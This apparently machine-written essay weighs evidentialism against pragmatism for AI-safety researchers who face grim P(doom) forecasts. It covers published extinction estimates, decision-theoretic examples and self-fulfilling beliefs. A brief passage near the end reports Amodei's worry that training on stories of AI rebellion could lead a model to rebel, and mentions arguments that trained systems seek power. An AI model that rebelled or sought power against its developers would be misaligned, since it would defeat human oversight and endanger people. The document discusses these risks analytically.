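# Separating credence from motivation when choosing AI safety strategy

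## Why can an honest forecast and the will to work pull apart?

AI safety is a field of research and policy aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Some people in the field think that nobody will solve this problem in time, and that humanity may not survive the failure. They can easily confuse the question of how likely success is with the question of what will keep them working for it.

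Someone who thinks success is unlikely often finds it hard to work. They can quickly relieve the strain by raising their estimate until the work feels worthwhile, or by stopping. The essay *fighting without hope*, from the online forum LessWrong, describes people who consider the work their best option but still struggle to stay motivated or avoid burnout. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a new parent who puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5% speculates about the cause. Depression often seems to set in when a person sees no path to an acceptable result, and the loss of drive may be useful because it stops people from continuing on a path that won't work. If this guess is roughly right, the loss of drive is a response to the forecast itself, and being told that the work matters may not help.

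Pessimism is fairly widespread. *Have we already lost?* (2026) concludes that the field has not passed the point after which catastrophe is likely and beyond its control. Even so, its writer had grown more pessimistic since 2024, as had others around them.

A grim forecast doesn't always reduce motivation. *fighting without hope* describes two people, Alice, who thinks her plan is 80% likely to work, and Bob, who gives his less than 10%. Both feel good about their plans and put in a lot of effort. Bob does so because he is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking on something so hard. The essay reports first-hand knowledge of people like Bob but has no data on how many others could become like him.

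### How widely the forecasts range

The gloomy forecast is usually called P(doom), meaning a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or, in most conversation, as a percentage. P(doom) had circulated among AI researchers for years before it reached a much larger public in September 2026. That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) wonders why this post provoked such a strong reaction when other insiders had said similar things before.

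Published forecasts cover nearly the whole probability scale. Those below come from a news explainer, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a hostile article, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), and the notes to the mathematician Klainerman's essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public in May and June 2026.

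| Who | Outcome | Time frame and conditions | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | Existential catastrophe | None given | 99.99% | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Extinction | None given | Over 95% | Shendruk |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, reportedly | Klainerman |
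| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | None given | About 50% | Klainerman |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | "Doom" | None given | 10–20% | Scribner |
| Median expert on the panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, rapid AI progress | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
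| Median expert on the panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, slow AI progress | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |

At the bottom of the range stands Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power, and that the figures depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond. The panel, for example, was asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Sudden extinction is one way for that to happen, so a coherent forecaster who gives the broader event 10% must give sudden extinction 10% or less. A future in which people survive but have no say over it would fall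 outside the panel's question, though some of the people in the table would call it doom.

Even then, experts still disagree about the risk. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may raise people's estimates, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn them. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

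Shendruk objects to estimating P(doom) at all. Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no cases to count. She calls P(doom) a hunch expressed as a percentage. Hinton more or less agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is reporting a gut feeling.

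This objection seems right about the evidence but too quick in its conclusion. A hunch is still a credence, and anyone who chooses or rejects a career in AI safety acts on some view of the odds, even if they never write it down. The objection does show that the evidence only loosely constrains the number. Nobody can talk themselves into a 70% chance of heads on a fair coin, but people can move their estimate for AI from 10% to 30%, or back, just by shifting emphasis among unsettled arguments, so a wish to feel better can easily influence it.

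### One mountain, six words

The dispute depends on a few terms that people conflate in everyday speech. If the leader of a mountaineering expedition gives her team a 10% chance of reaching the summit this season, that 10% is her *credence*.

*Calibration* is the match between credences and outcomes. If a climber is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things to which she gives 10% will happen. She can learn almost nothing about her calibration from a single failed climb, so she needs a long record. No such record is possible for human extinction. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, recommends pinning a forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting, but as Harford notes, waiting is not much use when the forecast is that everyone will be dead. Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested, which partly solves the problem. Tetlock now takes part in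 a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing harms of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute had its panel forecast an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 if it comes at all. A good record on such forecasts would be a modest reason to trust the same people on the largest risk, since extinction may well come about in a different way from an accident at a power plant.

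*Belief*, in the ordinary sense, means taking something to be true without assigning it a numerical probability. The leader believes that the mountain is there and that her team will probably not reach the top.

*Acceptance* is treating a claim as true for the purposes of a task, whatever one's credence in it. When the leader plans the final day, she assumes the team is at the highest camp in good weather, because otherwise there is no final day to plan. She drops that assumption when she considers the insurance, and goes back to her 10% estimate.

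*Hope* is wanting an outcome that one thinks is possible but not certain, together with the thoughts and actions this desire brings. A climber who thinks she has a 10% chance of reaching a summit can still picture the last ridge, train before breakfast, and check the weather more often than she needs to.

*Optimism* is expecting a good outcome, so it is a matter of credence. The leader hopes to reach the summit but isn't an optimist. Suppose a porter came for the wages and thinks the team has a 70% chance of reaching the summit. The porter is an optimist, but doesn't hope the team will succeed, because he doesn't care about the summit.

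### The rule of choice, and two places where motivation gets in

The standard rule in decision theory tells a person to choose the action with the highest expected value. To find it, take each way the world might be, multiply one's credence in that world by the value the action would have there, and add up the results:

EV(a) = Σ C(w) × V(a, w)

Here *a* is the action, *w* is a possible world, C(w) is the credence in that world, and V(a, w) is the value of the action in it.

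Suppose the expedition's leader thinks there is a 10% chance that conditions on the mountain will let her team reach the top. Reaching the summit is worth 100 to her, and she counts the money, toil and danger of the attempt as a loss of 4. Climbing then has an expected value of 0.1 × 96 + 0.9 × (−4) = 6, and staying at home has 0. She should go, even though she thinks she has a 90% chance of failing. With these values, the attempt stops being worthwhile only when her credence in success falls below 4%.

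The same arithmetic appears in discussions of AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes how Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure depends only on how much the risk falls, so a cut from 90% to 89.9% saves as many expected lives as a cut from 10% to 9.9%. A high P(doom) is therefore a reason to stop only if the work can no longer shift the odds enough to beat other uses of a person's time. Yudkowsky's 2022 post on "death with dignity" is about how to count very small shifts.

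Motivation can enter this calculation in two places.

Motivation can enter the decision as a consequence of the action. Suppose the leader considers a rest day at base camp. The delay subtracts 1 from the plan's value, but it leaves the team cheerful and strong enough to succeed in conditions that would have beaten a tired one, which raises the chance of reaching the top by 3 percentage points, to 13%. The plan is then worth 0.13 × 100 − 5 = 8, compared with 6 without the rest day. Her opinion of the mountain hasn't changed, but the state of her team is a fact about the world, like the depth of the snow, so under the rule she should count it. This principle is uncontroversial, though how far to take it when choosing a whole research strategy is a harder question.

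Motivation can also change the credence itself. The leader notices that everyone, herself included, makes little effort when they think the chance of reaching the summit is 10%, and she comes to believe it is about 40%. Nothing she has learned about the mountain supports the change. It does no harm if the only alternative is staying at home, since she should climb at either figure. But suppose she could instead climb a lower peak worth a safe 20. At 40% the high summit looks worth 36, so she heads for it, but at the honest 10% it is worth only 6, which is 14 less than the lower peak.

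The dispute is about this second entry. Yudkowsky calls the rule against it the epistemic-instrumental firewall. The rule looks obviously right in the example, which relies on an unstated assumption that the new confidence doesn't change the team's chances. In some cases, confidence improves them.

The pressure can also push a forecast towards pessimism. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes how its writer feels pulled towards a higher P(doom) because uncertainty is harder to bear than knowing the worst, and because bad news hurts less when no hope is left. The essay also warns that depression makes all of a person's predictions more pessimistic. So a low estimate of success doesn't prove that a forecast is honest.

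Motives can also act earlier, by influencing what a person looks into. Gowers admits that part of him had resisted thinking about extinction risk at all. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he would have to ask whether he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in the same way, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. In both cases he avoided evidence that might have changed his credence, rather than adjusting the credence itself.

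### What to believe, what to do, what to feel and say

Three questions follow, and a person can give a different kind of answer to each.

The first question is what to believe, and whether the benefits of holding a credence can ever be a reason to hold it or only evidence can. The second is which strategy to choose, where the effort a plan draws out of people might count in its favor. This second question includes whether it is acceptable to base a plan on an assumption one doubts, as the leader does with her final day.

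The third is what to feel and what to say. Neither Bob's pride in his colleagues nor the leader's hope commits them to a forecast. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* adds attention to the list, because a person who has an accurate belief about the danger but never thinks about it is hardly different from someone who lacks the belief.

Stating a credence aloud is more awkward than holding it privately, because the statement has other effects. Harford lists uses of public forecasts that have little to do with accuracy, including making small talk, getting attention and building a reputation. He also retells a story about the astrologer of King Louis XI of France, who predicted a lady's death so accurately that the king planned to have him killed. The king first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and the king let him live.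 A research leader who must give new recruits a P(doom) faces a much milder form of the same pressure, because the figure that would keep them working may not be the one the leader believes.

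## Can a benefit be a reason to believe?

Philosophers have long argued about whether the benefits of a belief can be a reason to hold it. *Evidentialism* is the view that only evidence for a claim can be a reason to believe it. *Pragmatism about belief* is the view that the benefits of holding a belief can also be reasons to hold it.

### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician William Clifford gave evidentialism its most famous defence in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. He imagines a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. The owner's doubts about the ship make him unhappy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he tells himself that she has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders of dishonesty. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes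 she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he got his belief by stifling doubts he should have investigated. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had made this voyage and many more safely, though nobody would have found out.

Clifford thinks the owner's belief was wrong as well as his action. He agrees that the owner had a duty to have the ship inspected, even if he stayed confident in her, but thinks this isn't enough. Someone who believes that a ship is sound, or even wants to believe it, can't examine her as fairly as someone in real doubt. Even a belief that leads to no action today makes similar beliefs easier to accept, and may lead to action years later.

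Clifford also thinks that no belief is entirely private. People learn their ways of thinking from one another, so even a villager talking in an alehouse can help keep a superstition alive. A man who believes whatever comforts him also teaches his friends that he doesn't much mind falsehood, and they begin to tell him what he wants to hear. Clifford compares this with theft. The victim may never miss the money, but the thief has made himself dishonest, and a society full of thieves stops being a society. Similarly, the habit of forming comforting beliefs does damage even if a single such belief may not. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

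Clifford adds that people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, because acting is how they get better evidence. A researcher who gives alignment a 5% chance of success can therefore work on it full time without breaking his rule, as long as she doesn't raise her estimate above what her evidence supports.

Clifford's argument has a weakness, though. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, finds three harms in the argument: unfounded beliefs tend to be false and so cause harm when people act on them, they encourage more unfounded beliefs, and they make people credulous. All three are consequences of believing, so Clifford's case is itself a pragmatic argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* notes. He forbids believing something for its benefits because he thinks the harms are too great, so an opponent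 only has to find a belief whose benefits are greater. The shipowner example also favors Clifford, because the shipowner's belief saves him money while other people drown. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford was hardly justified in using such a man to illustrate the wickedness of credulity.

### James's exception

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James replied to Clifford that people have two aims when they form beliefs, to gain truths and to avoid errors, and that these can conflict. Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets hurt.

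James doesn't conclude that people may believe whatever they like. He allows hopes and fears to settle a question only when the choice between two hypotheses meets four conditions:

- It is *live*, meaning that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities.
- It is *forced*, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing. "Love me or hate me" is not forced, because one can be indifferent.
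- It is *momentous*, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stake is large or the decision is hard to reverse. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.
- The evidence can't decide it.

James calls a choice that meets the first three a genuine option. Suppose the hypothesis is that someone will solve alignment in time. The choice is momentous. It is live for many people in the field, though optimism must be close to a dead hypothesis for Yudkowsky.

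Showing that the choice is forced is harder. Nobody has to pick between believing in success and believing in failure, because a person can hold a credence of 20% and go to work. James could answer, as he does for religion, that if some good comes only to believers, a person who suspends judgement loses it just as surely as a person who disbelieves. So if a researcher can work well only as an optimist, her choice is forced as far as good work is concerned. But someone like Bob, who works hard on a plan he expects to fail, would gain nothing from believing. James says in a footnote that religious faith would be superfluous if it made no difference to how people act.

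The last condition is the hardest to meet. Forecasters disagree so widely that the evidence clearly hasn't settled the matter for everyone. But a researcher who has weighed the arguments and arrived at 5% has a view of which side they favor, and James doesn't permit her to ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting position weak evidentialism. Under it, people must follow the evidence where it clearly favors one side, and may let their hopes decide only where it doesn't. At most, this would let someone who can't tell whether the chance is nearer 5% or 50% choose an estimate within that range.

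In science, James recommends waiting for evidence, because the facts of nature don't depend on what anyone believes and there is seldom any hurry. Whether a particular training method produces an honest model seems to be such a question, although commercial deadlines may create a hurry that James didn't expect. He still thinks the best investigator is eager for one side to be right and equally nervous about being fooled. He makes a separate case for beliefs that help make themselves true, such as trust between friends.

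### Three modern arguments for evidentialism

Ziska observes that philosophers now seldom defend evidentialism on moral grounds. They argue instead that a benefit, however large, is the wrong sort of thing to be a reason for belief.

Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, begins with what he calls transparency. When a person asks herself whether to believe that it is snowing, she looks out of the window. The question of whether to believe it turns into the question of whether it is snowing, and she can't reach a belief by considering how pleasant it would be to have one. His argument then runs as follows:

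1. A consideration is a reason for a person to believe something only if she could believe it for that reason.
2. She could believe it for that reason only if the consideration could move her in the way a premise does when she is deliberating about what to believe.
3. By transparency, only considerations that bear on whether the claim is true can move her in this way.
4. The benefits of believing a claim don't bear on whether it is true.
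5. So the benefits are not reasons to believe it.

Shah knows that wishes influence beliefs, but he thinks they do so through processes such as wishful thinking, in which people don't weigh reasons.

Shah's main opponent is Richard Foley, a pragmatist who accepts that an offer of a million dollars won't persuade anyone that the earth is flat. Foley thinks the money is still a reason to believe it, but one that people are psychologically unable to respond to. Shah replies that this leaves transparency unexplained. He thinks the best explanation is that a belief is correct only if it is true, and that this is part of what the word "belief" means. If he is right, anyone who asks whether to believe something is already committed to caring whether it is true.

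People often define a reason as a consideration that counts in favor of an attitude. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) that this definition is ambiguous, because two different sets of considerations can count in favor of a belief. The blog post *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons* (2005) explains her distinction with an offer of a million dollars to believe that grass is blue. A constitutive reason would bear on whether grass is blue, while the money is an extrinsic reason because it bears only on whether the belief would be good to have. Philosophers call considerations like the money reasons of the wrong kind.

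*Against the New Evidentialists* (Rinard, 2015) restates an argument by Thomas Kelly about someone who accepts Pascal's wager, which holds that belief in God is the best bet because the possible reward is infinite. He joins a church, takes part in its rituals and eventually believes. Later he decides that Pascal's calculation was wrong, but he doesn't stop believing. Kelly concludes that his belief was never based on the wager.

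Kelly has also argued against the idea that evidence matters only as a means to a person's goals. Suppose someone wants to avoid learning how a film ends, and a friend blurts it out. She now has an excellent reason to believe what the friend told her, even though she didn't want to know. The example seems to show that evidence can give people reasons to believe something whether or not knowing the truth serves their goals.

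### The pragmatists reply

Rinard answers Shah and Kelly with an example about socks. Suppose you are going snowshoeing and know that wool socks will keep you more comfortable than cotton ones. That is surely a reason to wear wool socks. But it leads you to wear them only by way of an intention to open a drawer and put them on, so it fails Shah's test. Later your feet overheat and the reason disappears, but you keep wearing the socks until you change them, so it fails Kelly's test too. If the tests rule out comfort as a reason for wearing socks, they are too strict to be much use in judging reasons for belief.

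An evidentialist might reply that comfort is really a reason for the intention to wear wool. Rinard responds with Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a person will receive a large sum if she intends today to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she drinks it. She knows there will be no point in drinking it, so it seems she can't form the intention for the money alone. The evidentialist's test would therefore rule out benefits as reasons for intentions as well.

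This reply succeeds against the tests, but as Rinard acknowledges, it doesn't show that benefits are reasons for belief. She thinks neither side has an argument that should convince the other. Her own position, Robust Pragmatism, goes further than most in holding that only benefits are reasons to believe. On this view, evidence matters because true beliefs are usually useful. If a friend tells you he will pick you up in a white Toyota, you have a reason to believe him because you want to find the car. When a truth has no practical use, believing it can still benefit you by satisfying your curiosity. The spoiled film is a difficult case for this view, since the listener was curious to see the film but didn't want the truth.

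In a later argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rinard proposes that beliefs should face the same standard as everything else a person might do or be, such as carrying an umbrella or walking the dog. This is simpler than having one standard for beliefs and another for the rest. Stephanie Leary, in her 2017 defence of practical reasons for belief, also asks evidentialists, who accept that benefits are reasons for action, to explain why belief is an exception. She argues that pointing to truth as the standard for belief only moves the question back a step, and that people can believe for practical reasons.

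In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (2016), Andrew Reisner makes a similar complaint about Hieronymi. He notes that people on their deathbeds sometimes reason that oblivion is too terrible to contemplate, so they will be reincarnated. This is bad reasoning if the standard is truth, but an evidentialist who dismisses it for that reason has assumed that truth is the only standard, which is what their argument was supposed to establish.

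### A belief that would save lives

Pragmatists often test their opponents with extreme cases. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, powerful aliens will destroy the earth unless you come to believe something you have no good evidence for. They offer you a pill that will produce the belief, and clearly you should take it.

Evidentialists can agree. They say the threat gives you a reason to *cause* the belief, or to want it, which differs from a reason to *believe*. Swallowing a pill is an action, and few would dispute that actions can have practical reasons. On this view, you would be right to swallow the pill even though the resulting belief would be unjustified.

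Reisner changes the case to block this answer. In the new version, you already have the belief, any attempt to cause it would cancel the benefit, and you have no desire to have it. Your belief alone has saved the world, but the evidentialist can't point to an action or desire of yours that was right. Reisner finds it odd, and rather high-minded, to say that nothing about you is as it ought to be.

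Shah's article offers evidentialists a response by distinguishing what would be wonderful from what someone has a reason to do. It might be wonderful if a man jumped over the moon, but he has no reason to do so. An evidentialist can likewise say it's wonderful that you had the belief, much as it would be wonderful if you happened to have a blood type that saved a life. We can value the rescue without judging the person. Whether this response is enough probably depends on which view the reader already favors.

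### A researcher at 5%

*The Game of Belief* (2019) raises the possibility, closer to AI safety, that the strength of a person's motivation might depend on incorrect beliefs. Suppose a researcher's evidence supports a 5% chance that alignment will succeed, but she knows she would work much better if she thought the chance was 50%. Suppose too, very generously, that her extra work would raise the real chance from 5% to 5.1%. By Gowers's arithmetic, that would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

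An evidentialist would tell her to hold a credence of 5%, or 5.1% if she has good evidence that she will do the extra work. That extra tenth of a point is legitimate, like the climbers' gain from a rest day, but she has no evidence for the remaining 44.9 points. The eight million lives give her a strong reason to find some way of working as well as she would at 50%, and perhaps even to take a pill that raised her credence, but the higher credence would still be unjustified.

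A pragmatist would count the lives as a reason to have the 50% credence. But Rinard includes moral considerations among the practical ones, so a pragmatist must also count how the credence would affect the researcher's other decisions. Suppose it led her to neglect work on limiting the damage if alignment fails, and this neglect lowered humanity's chances by 0.2 percentage points. The belief would then do twice as much harm as good, and the pragmatist would join the evidentialist in recommending 5%. The two would disagree about her case only if the optimism helped her work more than it did harm elsewhere. That is hard to arrange, because she uses the same credence whenever she decides what to work on and what to warn people about.

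Pragmatists who think that evidence and benefits both count must also explain how to combine them. Even Leary, in *Epistemic Reasons for Action*, finds it puzzling that evidential reasons should matter so much to what people ought to believe and so little to what they ought to do. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, concludes from the problem of combining evidence and benefits that there are no practical reasons for belief. He pays special attention to ties. If the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, a person should suspend judgement, but if two holidays are equally attractive, she may pick either. It isn't clear what rule could cover cases that mix evidence and benefits.

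Bradley (2024), in *How to Combine Epistemic and Practical Reason*, thinks the two kinds of reason can be combined. On his theory, the answer depends on how strong each kind is and on the distance between the credence the evidence supports and the most useful credence. For the researcher, this distance is 45 points. Presumably a small benefit could justify a move from 5% to 6% more easily than a move to 50%.

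Much of the dispute disappears once people separate "it would be good to have the belief" from "the belief is justified." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* defines evidentialism as a thesis about the kind of justification that knowledge requires. A pragmatist can accept that thesis and still think that an unjustified belief is sometimes worth having. *Reasons for Belief in Context* (Bradley, 2023) argues that the disagreement disappears when speakers make their context explicit. This is nearly right in the researcher's case, since both sides can agree that her evidence supports 5%, that a credence of 50% might be useful, and that its usefulness is not evidence of success.

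The remaining disagreement is partly theoretical. Rinard wants a single verdict on whether the researcher should have the belief, and wouldn't be satisfied with "useful but unjustified." The disagreement also matters in practice once the researcher has talked herself into a credence of 50%. An evidentialist would want her to look at the evidence again and correct the figure. A pragmatist who thinks the belief is worth keeping has to grant that she has some reason not to look, even though the shipowner came to trust his ship by avoiding the evidence in the same way.

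### Who bears the risk

James defends a right to believe "at our own risk." He says of religion that his own stake is important enough to let him choose between risking error and risking missing a truth. Clifford's shipowner risked other people's lives, so James's defence, as he states it, doesn't cover the shipowner, and on this point James and Clifford are closer than their reputations suggest.

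Unlike the shipowner, an alignment researcher is on the ship too, because if AI kills everyone, she dies as well. She is therefore less likely to be indifferent to the danger, but that doesn't entitle her to choose the risk for everyone else, most of whom have never heard of her.

Suppose she has to advise a company on whether to release a powerful system, and she uses the hopeful 50% that motivates her work as the probability that the system is safe, when her evidence supports only 5%. Suppose also that a safe release is a gain of 2 to the public and an unsafe one is a loss of 1, which is far too lenient if the danger is a catastrophe. At 50%, the release appears to be worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she recommends it. At 5%, it is worth 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85, so on her own evidence she should oppose it.

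Wishful belief does seem worse in this situation, and each side can explain why. An evidentialist can say that the credence is no less justified than if the believer were the only person at risk, but that she has also failed in a duty to others to find out whether the system is safe. For a pragmatist, the harm to the public counts in full against holding the belief. A person who feels the benefits of the belief and never meets the people it harms is likely to overlook that harm.

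A belief isn't objectionable merely because it affects someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who tells an injured child that a medical procedure won't hurt, knowing that people who expect pain tend to feel more of it. The parent has no evidence about this procedure, but the child who adopts the unsupported belief is also the one who gets the relief, whereas the emigrants got nothing from the shipowner's peace of mind.

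Clifford's most relevant point here is that the shipowner could have had the ship inspected however confident he felt. Because an owner who wants his ship to sail is a poor judge of whether it is seaworthy, he should have given the job to someone with no stake in the voyage. Similarly, a researcher who hopes to see an AI system released can have it evaluated by someone with no stake in the release.

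## What if confidence changes the odds?

Clifford's ship was no safer because its owner trusted it. James thought that some beliefs are different, because holding them helps to make them true. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) reprints an example from James's essay *The Sentiment of Rationality*. A climber in the Alps is stuck where the only escape is a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If he trusts himself, he may manage a leap he couldn't have made otherwise. If he is afraid, or has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to act on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls into the abyss.

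The criticism of Clifford is a little unfair, since his rule would have let the climber jump even when the odds were poor. But being allowed to jump wouldn't have given the climber the confidence that makes a successful jump more likely.

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a version of the problem that reduces the psychology to one rule. In her case, Leap, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of getting across equals his credence that he will. If his credence is 20%, for example, his chance is also 20%. Telling him to match his credence to his chance doesn't help him choose a credence, because any credence would match.

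### The calibrated credence

Let *c* be a person's credence that they will succeed, and let *f(c)* be their actual chance of success when they have that credence. The credence is calibrated when the two are equal:

c = f(c)

In Leap, f(c) = c, so every credence from 0 to 1 is calibrated. Suppose we also score the jumper's accuracy, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between his credence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. His expected penalty is c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c², which simplifies to c(1 − c). This is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends, so if he cared only about accuracy, he would be equally content to be certain of falling or certain of crossing. Because he wants to live, he has a practical reason to choose certainty of crossing, and he has no evidence against it.

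Now let f(c) = 0.02 + 0.03c. Confidence still raises the chance of success, from 2% with no confidence to 5% with complete confidence. But the only calibrated credence is 0.02 ÷ 0.97, or about 2.06%. A person who is certain of success has a real chance of 5%, so they overestimate it by 95 percentage points, and they keep that 5% chance only while they remain certain. If they lower their credence to 5%, their chance drops to 2.15%, and two more corrections bring both figures to about 2.06%.

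James's climber probably fits neither rule. Suppose his chance is 0.1 whenever his credence is below 0.5, because he hesitates, and 0.7 whenever it is 0.5 or higher, because he commits himself. Then credences of 0.1 and 0.7 are both calibrated. Any credence between them is wrong. For example, a climber who is 30% confident has only a 10% chance. The width of the gap and the strength of his legs are the same in both cases, so he can't use evidence about them to choose between 0.1 and 0.7.

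Even an evidentialist can allow the climber to be confident here. *Grit* (Morton and Paul, 2019) assumes that benefits are never grounds for belief, but it still allows for self-fulfilling beliefs. On its account, anything that justifies such a belief has to be the fact that holding it makes it accurate, and the benefits of holding it don't count. The climber's wish to survive may prompt him to form the belief, but its support comes from the chance he will have once he holds it.

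So confidence has to improve the odds by about as much as it raises the credence. Suppose the expedition leader talks herself from 10% to 40%, and this lifts her team's real chance from 10% to 13%. With the earlier values, the attempt is now worth 13 − 4 = 9 instead of 6. She is still 27 points too confident, and she has passed up the lower peak, which was worth a safe 20.

### Whose belief, and whose odds?

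A researcher might be in the climber's position with a year-long experiment. If she expects to finish it, she asks for help early and repeats the runs that fail. If she doubts she will, she drifts towards easier work and never finishes. Either expectation could be calibrated, because each affects whether she finishes, so she may as well have the hopeful one.

Her confidence has little effect, however, on whether humanity survives AI. The researcher in the earlier example raised the real chance of success only from 5% to 5.1% by being optimistic. If the chance rises linearly with her credence, her only calibrated credence is 5%. For 50% to be calibrated as well, her confidence would have to add 45 percentage points to humanity's chances. The outcome depends mostly on the difficulty of alignment and on what other researchers, companies and governments do. So the exemption for self-fulfilling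 beliefs covers "I will finish this experiment" but not "we will survive." These beliefs are easy to confuse because either outcome can be called success.

If a whole field became more confident at once, the effect could be much larger. But no single member decides how confident the field is. For her, her colleagues' confidence is a fact about the world that she should estimate like any other.

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described the belief that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief." It can be both because it claims that doom is inevitable, not just that it will happen. If people gave up because they thought doom was inevitable, and doom followed, they would have helped cause it and still been wrong, since they could have acted differently.

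Whether the belief would bring about doom depends on who holds it. One researcher who despairs and quits takes away only her own contribution. Fatalism among powerful people could matter a great deal, because legislators who think nothing can be done won't pass rules, and the head of an AI company who expects a catastrophe whoever builds the technology may see little point in holding back. But a grim forecast can also motivate people to prevent the catastrophe. A government that believed the title of Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have an overwhelming reason to stop anyone from building it. Amodei's remark is therefore plausible about fatalism among powerful people, but it isn't an objection to a high P(doom). Someone who puts P(doom) at 90% and keeps working hasn't made the mistake he describes.

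Amodei also raises a stranger possibility, that an AI model's own beliefs could change the odds. Developers train models on text that includes many science-fiction stories about AI rebelling against humanity. He worries that these stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behavior and so cause it to rebel. A person's private credence plays no part in this. Developers would have to change the writing that models learn from, or the rest of their training, and they can do that at any level of optimism.

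None of this is evidence that doom is unlikely, because a forecast can be both harmful and correct. Amodei argues separately that doom is unlikely, and says that pessimists mistake a vague argument about why trained systems would seek power for a proof. In his view, they assume that models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's research has found them to be psychologically more complex. Those arguments might lead a pessimist to lower their P(doom), but his remark about self-fulfilment gives them no reason to.

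### Resolving to do what one will probably fail to do

Even in a personal project, confidence often doesn't raise the odds of success enough to justify itself. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić, 2012) describes a smoker who decides to quit. She has read that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good, and she has no special reason to think she will do better. Believing that she won't smoke again would go against the evidence, but Marušić thinks that without this belief her decision isn't serious, because deciding is meant to settle what she will do. Anyone who promises lifelong marriage while knowing the divorce rate faces the same problem.

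Marušić argues that when an action is up to us and it is rational to decide to do it, we should believe that we will do it, and that practical reasons are the right standard for that belief. He considers this the best case against evidentialism.

The argument depends on its claim about seriousness, which looks too strong. Marušić says it is hard to see why a smoker who expects to relapse would move her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. One answer is that the move improves her chances. He replies that it is irrational to act as if she will quit while believing that she probably won't, and that she should plan for failure instead. But changing tables is easy, so it is worth doing even if she puts her chance of quitting at 20%. Knowing the odds can also make a person more serious. A gambler who expects to relapse has a better reason than a confident one to ask the casino to bar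 him. The argument is stronger for promises, because someone who vows to stay with a partner for life undermines the vow by adding that they probably won't manage it.

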